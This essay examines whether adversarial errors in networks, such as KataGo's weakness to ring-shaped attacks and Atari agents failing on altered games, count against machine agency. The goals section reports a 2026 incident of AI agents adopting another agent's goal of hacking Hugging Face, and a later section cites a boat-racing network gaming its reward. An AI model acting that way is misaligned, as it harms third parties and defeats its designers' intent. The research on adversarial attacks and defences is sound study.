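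Reading a network's internal states without changing them gives weaker results, as an older study shows. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten altered versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each meant to produce a different wrong label. One unit in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. In the altered ones, it responded to many kinds of object, most of which the network mislabelled as birds, and it didn't respond to real birds. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units do not truly detect objects or their parts.

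Their results show that an attack can change more than the final comparison of scores, but they do not settle what the unit means. If it means "bird head", it misrepresented the altered pictures, which it could do while still having that meaning. The amount of disturbance also varied between networks. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an altered picture's state was on average only 7% further from those of ordinary pictures of its original class than those were from one another, compared with 34% in ResNet-18.

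Researchers could combine the two methods to study the panda. They would first look for a state that follows the animal's shape across pictures with different textures, and check on unaltered pictures that changing this state changes the label. They would then read the state in the attacked picture. If it still had its usual value for a panda, the network would have represented the animal's shape but given it too little weight. If it had moved to the value for a gibbon, and restoring the original value brought back the label "panda", the state would have misrepresented the animal and caused the error. If a thorough search found no such state, the critic would have good evidence that the network never used the panda's shape, even in the photograph it labelled correctly.

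## Adversarial failures in systems that choose actions

Unlike a classifier, which labels a single picture, a program that plays a game or controls a robot chooses one action after another, and each choice affects the situations it meets next. An attacker can therefore cause errors by steering the program into situations it handles badly, without altering its inputs directly. These sequences of actions also give researchers much more behaviour to study when they ask what a network represents.

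### How a network learns to act

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of the current state, such as the picture on a video game's screen, and chooses an action, such as jumping. The game moves to a new state and may give a reward, such as points. The rule by which the program chooses an action in each state is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average of

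r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.999, a reward that comes 500 steps later counts for 61% of its size.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. It usually gives each possible action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Many such networks also estimate the value of a state, the total reward expected from that point on. The training data do not label the right action for any state, so training can strengthen any behavior that tends to bring rewards.

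### Changed pixels and strange opponents

A policy network that receives pixels has the same weakness as an image classifier. An attacker can use the gradient to find a small change to the screen that lowers the score of the best action. In 2017, a team led by Huang did this to networks that played Atari games and made them play much worse. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), most later attacks on reinforcement learning also altered the network's observations.

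These attacks require control over the network's inputs, which an ordinary opponent in a game does not have. In 2020, a team led by Adam Gleave studied contests between simulated humanoid robots and trained opponents that could only move their own bodies. The opponents learned to defeat one particular trained player with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Researchers call such an opponent's strategy an adversarial policy.

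The simulated robots were less capable than people, and opponents could often beat them by causing small changes in the robots' movements. Stronger players might therefore not have this weakness.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

Go is a good test because programs play it far better than people. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 × 19 points, and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all of its liberties, as *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) explains. A group is dead if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does, and alive otherwise. The rules alone determine whether a group is dead, so the answer doesn't depend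 on how people see it, as the right label for a photograph does.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches ahead by trying promising sequences and evaluating the positions they lead to. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

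In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested the real program, KataGo, by training an adversary against a fixed copy of it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Apart from this, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

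Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the protected program, and it found a different weakness. This adversary places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a large ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

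This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million, which take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. In five positions from lost games, KataGo chose a losing move even after a billion visits.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it ranked as a novice on a public Go server and amateurs can beat it. It must therefore be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

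People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

Two other superhuman programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

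### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but training it further made it effective again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

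| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost relative to the network's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on rings | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Network after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
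| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure for computation is high because the transformer had little training and because most of the computation went into training the original adversary, from which the transformer's adversary started.

All but one of these adversaries built rings. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

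The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But this network had also become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended KataGo of 2022. Each round's defender learned to beat the previous adversary, but a new adversary could still win with rings that looked only slightly different to people. An amateur could defend against all of these attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

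*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In games that started from positions with rings, the original adversary won 24% of the time against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, both networks were small, and nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, as was done when the other defences failed.

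KataGo's creator, David Wu, told Scientific American in 2024 (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Crafted inputs can also mislead agents built on language models. Gleave argued in the same article that if researchers cannot remove such weaknesses from Go programs, they are unlikely to soon remove similar ones from chatbots.

### Whether KataGo represents a dead group

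Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. KataGo may instead represent how many liberties a group has, but compute the number by a method that fails on these shapes.

Wu described such a method in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone's liberties added along the way. This works for a line of stones or a branching group. In a ring, the total can come back to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again. If a ring of 20 stones has 4 liberties, a total that travels 40 steps in one direction goes round twice and reaches 8, so the network would treat a group in danger as safe.

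To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

Experiments with small edits to the board support this explanation. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. This didn't change any group's status or number of liberties, or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Bowers and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment for vision.

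KataGo misjudges groups that form rings but judges most other groups very well. If it had no concept of a dead group, it should misjudge those other groups too. Its errors fit better with what Boge calls a functional concept proxy, a state that works like a concept in many tasks but not all.

On Shea's theory, such a state could still represent liberties. KataGo's success depends on tracking how close its groups are to capture, so the best explanation of that success is that the count represents the number of liberties. The count would then be wrong on a ring. A critic could reply that the state represents the running total, which is correct even on a ring. This objection is weaker here than it was for gibbons and gibbon-like textures, because matching the real number of liberties more closely would help KataGo win more games. But if rings hardly ever occurred in training, a closer match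 would have won very few extra games there, so some doubt remains.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on a ring and a broken ring. A few channels in layer 26, each covering the whole board, responded very differently to the two. Moving a stone when the ring was already broken had no such effect. Adversarial training changed the same channels. Some of KataGo's internal states therefore depend on whether a group forms a ring, although this could just be a result of the wrong count. To test whether these channels cause the error, researchers would have to replace the channels' activity on the ring with their activity on the broken ring and see whether the evaluation improves.

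Wu's account has more difficulty explaining the vision transformer, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer may have learned a similar shortcut because its training also included few rings. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer could turn out either way. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play itself, in which a program plays only against opponents that reason as it does.

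A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation either. The network from the nine rounds had encountered many rings and still failed on new variants, so it had probably learned to handle particular kinds of ring rather than to count liberties around any ring. The mixed network may not have learned a general method. Ju and colleagues trained it to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, with +1 for black and −1 for white. On positions with rings, its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. A network that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1, so the improvement may partly reflect lower confidence in wrong predictions.

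### Easier games, lower scores

Unlike KataGo, which fails on a rare shape, other networks fail when a familiar game becomes easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games, by changing values in each game's memory as it ran. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

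About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. On average, people did better on 13 of the altered games and worse on the other two. The networks did worse on most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, which was the least affected of the networks that learn directly from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

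In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so a network can use the paddle to work out where the ball is. Maps of the pixels that matter most to the network highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes it look as if the network follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was coming towards the network's side. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but networks that relied on the paddle did worse.

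The network's state could stand for the ball's height or the paddle's height. If it stands for the ball's height, it misrepresents that height when the paddle freezes. If it stands for the paddle's height, it is still correct, and the network is using it wrongly.

A program that represents every object on the screen can still rely on the wrong one. Delfosse and colleagues also tested programs that receive either the objects and their positions or images with everything except the objects masked out. Changes of colour hardly affected these programs, but many changes to how the game worked still greatly lowered their scores.

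The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and networks. Delfosse and colleagues deliberately chose variations on which most networks did worse and on which they expected people to do as well as before or better. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the networks got no further training. Many of the changes are large and visible, so these tests are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. But stopping the cars should not make a road harder to cross, so a lower score on that variation is good evidence that the network had learned something other than how to avoid cars.

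### Detectors for coins and buzzsaws

Atari games change little from one attempt to the next, so a network can rely on cues that happen to work in one setting. CoinRun, by contrast, generates a new layout for every level. The player runs and jumps through the level to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws.

Researchers who trained a convolutional network on CoinRun found patterns of activity in one of its middle layers that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They edited the weights to suppress the response to buzzsaws. The network then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The network had therefore used this response to avoid buzzsaws. It must have had other ways to detect them too, because making the buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised the failure rate to 32%.

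The detectors also made mistakes. In one level, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin detector, and the network's estimate of its chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. This error and the editing experiment together come close to meeting all three of Harding's criteria for representation, since the network used the information and could misrepresent it.

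Variety in the training levels seems to matter. A network trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of them but fewer than two thirds of new ones. The researchers could interpret few of its features, and it seemed to have memorised how long each level took. They suggested that networks develop understandable features when their training is varied enough, but they considered this far from proven.

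Even the well-trained network may not have learned what a buzzsaw looks like in general. When the researchers used the gradient to generate images that strongly activate its features, they got only shapeless clouds of colour. They think the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels, which are reliable cues in CoinRun because the game draws its objects from a small set of pictures.

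## The argument from adversarial errors against machine agency

The failures of KataGo and the Atari-playing networks suggest an argument that such systems only appear to act:

1. Agents act because of how they represent their situation.
2. To do so, a system needs internal states that track the objects in the situation and the relations between them.
3. Adversarial errors show that a network's outputs depend on details that have nothing to do with those objects and relations.
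4. So the network does not act as agents do.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers hold parts of it, but none of those discussed here states it whole.

### Where the steps come from

The idea that agents act because of how they represent their situation comes from the philosophy of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory holds that an agent's own mental states cause their intentional actions. For example, a woman acts when she opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. A man's arm jerking during a seizure is not an action, because his beliefs and desires don't cause it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) names Alvin Goldman, Donald Davidson and Fred Dretske among those who hold that agents must act on mental states such as beliefs and desires.

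Fewer writers say that these states must track objects and relations. *Active Inference* (2026) follows Davidson and ties rational action to a world model, which connects an agent's mental states to states of the world. Among published works, Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Ward is more inclined to call a system an agent if it adapts robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals, because this suggests that it has learned a rich causal model of the world. Language models may fall short because they sometimes change their behaviour in response to spurious features of a prompt. But Ward treats agency as a matter of degree and does not conclude that such models have no agency.

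Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, conclude from the panda example that the network has learned spurious correlations and does not understand what it is to be a panda. Their case depends less on the example than it seems to, because they think understanding requires a subject that is aware of meanings. They accept that training can make networks resist such attacks, but they would still deny that a resistant network understands. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a definition meant to fit machines as well as people, and argues that deep networks often do understand.

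*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) comes close to the argument's conclusion, suggesting that AI agents lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. But its reason is that they are not known to have mental states in the traditional sense, and it does not rely on adversarial errors.

### Useful attributions of goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less of an agent. One could predict a chess program's moves by tracing the electrical signals in the computer or studying the program's code, but it is far easier to ask what a player who knew the position and wanted to win would do. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it is a good way to predict its behaviour.

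Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses the same test for the lowest level of agency. A pocket calculator fails it. Saying that the calculator wants to get its sums right does not improve anyone's predictions, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. A bacterium that reliably avoids harmful substances passes, and so does a chess program.

This is only the bottom of one of Dung's five dimensions of agency:

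- goal-directedness, which at higher levels means choosing actions by calculating the value of their outcomes;
- autonomy, the ability to start acting without a prompt and to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge;
- efficacy, the ability to affect the world without human help;
- planning, which improves as a system can look further ahead;
- intentionality, the ability to act for reasons.

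A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, but it must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* lists Dung among those who require beliefs and desires, but Dung requires beliefs only for intentionality.

Adversarial errors need not make the intentional stance less useful. If we say that KataGo wants to win and believes its ring of stones is safe, we would expect it to play elsewhere while its opponent closes in, and to rate its chances highly until the end. KataGo does both. If we say that GoogLeNet believes the panda is a gibbon, we can predict only that it will output "gibbon", because the network does nothing else with the picture. But the stance was no more useful for predicting GoogLeNet's output when the label was right.

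A critic could reply that Dennett's test is too easy to pass. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that every system with outputs can look as if it is pursuing a goal. One could say that a thermostat stuck on 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero for every outcome makes all behaviour equally good and so fits anything a system does. Some further principle has to separate real goals from empty ones, and Dennett's criterion of usefulness is one candidate. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent depends on a chosen frame, which also determines where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

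Looking inside the system does not avoid these difficulties. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find technical and conceptual problems both in behavioural tests for goals and in attempts to locate goals in a model's internal states. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the more moderate position that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

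That evidence is getting stronger. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, after another AI agent gave it to them. Anyone defending the site would have had good reason to ask what the agents were trying to do, even if a small perturbation could have fooled them.

The critic can still insist on a stricter notion of agency, but would have to defend it. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to account for simpler forms of agency. An argument that starts from how people act for reasons may therefore exclude most animals as well as machines.

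### The bird and the red pellets

Dretske's theory is stricter than Dennett's, because it requires a real internal state that causes the behaviour. For Dretske, action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that an output must meet to count as an action:

- some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment;
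- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state;
- it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and they taste good, so a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred when gravel was in view instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed. In Dretske's view, the state comes to represent red pellets through this learning, and the bird then pecks because of what the state represents.

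The requirement to learn excludes thermostats, whose designers connected the internal state to the output. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin replied that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original form.

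Dretske thus agrees that agents act because of how they represent their situation, but the representation can be very simple. The bird needs a state that correlates with red pellets, but not separate states for a pellet's parts or for how they fit together. It would probably peck at red glass beads too, and it would still be acting.

### Painted sticks and beer bottles

Real animals make mistakes like this. A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. In Western Australia, males of a large jewel beetle try to mate with discarded beer bottles. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, who described this behaviour in 1983, attributed it to the bottles' brown colour and the small bumps on the glass, which reflect light much as a female's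 back does.

These responses cannot depend much on how an animal's parts are arranged, since the rod has no eyes and the bottle has no legs. The chick and the beetle respond to crude cues that usually go with the right object, much as a network may use fur-like texture to identify a dog. Unlike adversarial perturbations, the differences between the rod or bottle and the real thing are obvious to people, which makes the animals' mistakes more striking. Yet few people would conclude from such mistakes that gulls and beetles are not agents.

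A critic might say that pecking and courting are reflexes, not actions. Dretske could partly agree, since a newly hatched chick has not learned to peck at red things. But the bird in Butlin's example did learn to peck at red pellets, and its cue may be just as crude. The critic must then either deny that this bird acts or accept that an action can depend on a crude cue.

A better reply is that gulls can do much more than peck at red spots. An adult gull finds its way back to its nest and steals food from rivals, which must require it to keep track of objects and their locations. The chick's mistake would then be one weak point in an animal that otherwise represents its surroundings well. This is plausible, but it means that one kind of error can't show whether an animal is an agent, and the same would have to apply to a network.

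### Learning from what comes next

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because even the image classifier AlexNet meets them. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity in AlexNet, and training connects this pattern to the label "panda" because the two occur together. Butlin does not consider AlexNet an agent, because it performs a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

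The missing element, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value that an output has because of what it makes possible later. Suppose a program can turn left or right. Turning right earns 1 point and ends the game. Turning left earns nothing, but leads to a room with a chest worth 10 points. A program trained by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

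r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ again makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose all the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program adds the whole difference each time. The first time it turns left, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for turning left stays at zero. It then opens the chest, and the estimate for opening it rises to 10. The next time it turns left, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. From then on the program ranks left above right, although right gives a larger immediate reward.

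AlexNet's training could not produce such a preference. Each image came with its correct label, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which image it received next. Butlin therefore holds that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that takes account of how those outputs affect later inputs and rewards. Such a system remains an agent after its training ends. By this standard, a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, but reinforcement learning could later make it one.

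### Four systems

On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent and how easily it is fooled are separate questions. The table applies Dretske's conditions and Butlin's to two classifiers and two game players. The last entry is a program that learns noughts and crosses by Q-learning. The game has only a few thousand positions, so the program can learn the best move in each, and no opponent can then beat it.

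| System | Easy to fool? | Did it learn from the later effects of its outputs? | Agent on Dretske's conditions, as Butlin applies them? | Agent on Butlin's account? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary image classifier | yes | no | yes | no |
| Adversarially trained classifier | less so | no | yes | no |
| Atari-playing network | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Noughts-and-crosses program | no | yes | yes | yes |

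In adversarial training, the network affects which images it is trained on next, because the attacker computes new perturbations from the current network. But the loss still scores each image separately, so the network never learns to give an answer now in order to make later images easier.

An even clearer case is a network that copies an agent. Researchers could record what an Atari-playing network does on each screen and train a second network to imitate it, using the recorded actions as the correct labels. Butlin argues that the imitator is not an agent, because its own training did not depend on what the actions led to. If the copy were perfect, the same altered screens would fool both networks. Only the original would be an agent, but no one could tell from their errors which one it was.

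Butlin holds that agency depends on a system's history, and accepts that two systems with identical behaviour can therefore differ in agency. Some will find this odd and take it as an objection. A critic who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now needs a different account.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese on an icy floor. If the mouse knows that the ice has become more slippery or that the cheese is now more likely to be on the left, it will choose differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

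This definition makes some failures more relevant to agency than others. The Atari networks that did worse when a change made the game easier for people failed to adapt to a world that worked differently. A perturbation too faint to see doesn't change what any action does, so an error it causes is weak evidence of whether the network would adapt. Even for the Atari networks, the conclusion depends on what we count as the system. A network with fixed weights may be unable to adapt, but the network together with its training program could learn the new game.

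### One kind of error and a general capacity

Even if acting requires states that track objects and relations, adversarial errors alone can't show that a network lacks them, because a network can mislabel a panda and still encode the animal's shape. A driver dazzled by the sun may misread a road sign and fail to stop, but is still an agent who acted on a mistake. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco give the example of an altered stop sign that fools a classifier. If a self-driving car fails to brake as a result, the error is in what the car detected. Whether the car is an agent depends on how the rest of its system uses such information.

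Errors could show that a system lacks a capacity if they were so common and varied that the capacity no longer explained the system's successes. Even then, the comparison with people has to be fair. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for critics' bias of comparing machines with an idealised picture of human thought.

Buckner compares networks that exploit flaws in their rewards with people who do the same in video games. A network trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses without finishing the race. Critics take such behaviour as a sign that the network does not understand its task. *Fallout 4* players found that they gained a little experience each time they built and dismantled a copper statue of a baseball player, and some did this for twelve hours straight. Nobody concludes that these players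 misunderstood what they were doing, and the usual response is to fix the game.

The two cases are not quite alike, because the players know they are exploiting a flaw and can go back to the story whenever they like, while the boat network may have no other way of playing. Still, Buckner's example shows that behaviour can look pointless to an observer without casting doubt on whether the players are agents.

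### Acting at cross purposes

Even a system that represents its surroundings well could work against itself. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026) that an agent's representations must also have some coherence. If beliefs and goals are just patterns in behaviour, as on Dennett's view, coherence comes automatically, because behaviour that constantly undermined itself would not show such patterns. But if they are real internal states, as realists hold, a system could have many of them and still act at cross purposes. Shea therefore proposes that realists should treat mechanisms for coherence as a further dimension of agency.

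Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also to keep the respect of friends. The guest has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. A guest who kept filling a plate and then putting the food back would achieve neither goal. Shea adds that people are often incoherent, and that the risk of incoherence grows as a system's ways of choosing actions become more complex.

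KataGo can lose a ring and still be coherent, because its moves all serve one goal and fit together if the ring is as safe as it estimates. The panda error comes closer to incoherence. If some of the network's states still indicated a panda's shape while its final state indicated a gibbon, the network would contain conflicting representations and nothing to reconcile them. But a classifier has no goals that this conflict could undermine.

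An attacker might make a game-playing network incoherent by altering every second frame, so that it stepped left, then right, then left again. Each step could still be a sensible response to the frame the network received, in which case the problem would lie in perception. A change that altered the balance between goals would be more serious. For example, a delivery robot that normally slows down near people might speed past them when a faint pattern appears on a wall, even though it detects them just as well as before. The pattern would have changed how the robot weighs speed against safety, and Shea's requirement concerns the stability of that weighing.

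The spurious prompt features in Ward's example might change either what a language model treats as true or which goals it favours. Researchers cannot tell which from a lower score. They would need to give the system the same conflict between goals many times, vary only irrelevant details, and check that it still had the facts right whenever its choice changed.

### Reliability and reasons

Adversarial errors bear on how much of an agent a system is. Even minimal goal-directedness, as Dung defines it, requires a system to aim for certain states in many kinds of situations and maintain them despite disturbances. *Math for AI safety* also treats agency as a matter of degree, using a thermostat, a chess engine and a human as examples. A system is a less reliable agent if a tiny change stops it from pursuing its goal effectively.

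A system's reliability depends on who chooses the situations it faces. KataGo, a Go program, very reliably beats ordinary opponents, but not an opponent who knows how to create the rings of stones that it misjudges.

Critics might instead use adversarial errors to argue that networks don't act for reasons. According to Dung, Butlin argued in 2023 that some reinforcement learning systems do act for reasons. These systems learn which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use this to choose what to do. Butlin concluded that they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this shows only a high level of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons also requires beliefs, which must be reasons for the system itself.

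Dung takes the conditions for belief from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. The system's information must be separate enough from its motivation to serve different goals. The information must also have some structure, typically with elements that stand for objects, properties or substances. Finally, the system must be able to adjust the information in response to new evidence. Dung proposes that a system with such beliefs acts for reasons if it can also reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them.

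Adversarial errors could be evidence against any of these abilities. KataGo's confidence stays high while its opponent surrounds the ring in full view, so it fails to adjust to new evidence, at least for groups of that shape. The panda example raises a question about reflection. A person who sees a straight stick look bent in water can recognise that the appearance is misleading. Buckner suggests that a classifier may report what a picture looks like without being able to check whether the thing is really there, a distinction that young children and adult chimpanzees also find hard. This can explain only some adversarial errors, since Dujmović and colleagues point out that people and networks do not agree at all on adversarial images made by some well-known methods.

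People may not meet a very strict standard of reflection either. In experiments on choice blindness, which Buckner also describes, researchers ask people to choose between options and then secretly hand them one they did not pick. Most people readily explain why they chose it. If acting for reasons required accurate knowledge of those reasons, people would often not be acting for reasons.

A more modest requirement is that the facts that justify an action also help cause it. The Pong networks that followed the opponent's paddle usually moved to the right place, but the position of the ball justified the move. Using an indirect sign is not in itself a failure. A goalkeeper may dive left because of how a striker's hips turn, but the hips matter only because they indicate where the ball will go, and the goalkeeper watches the ball once it is in the air. The networks relied on the paddle even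 though the ball was also in their input.
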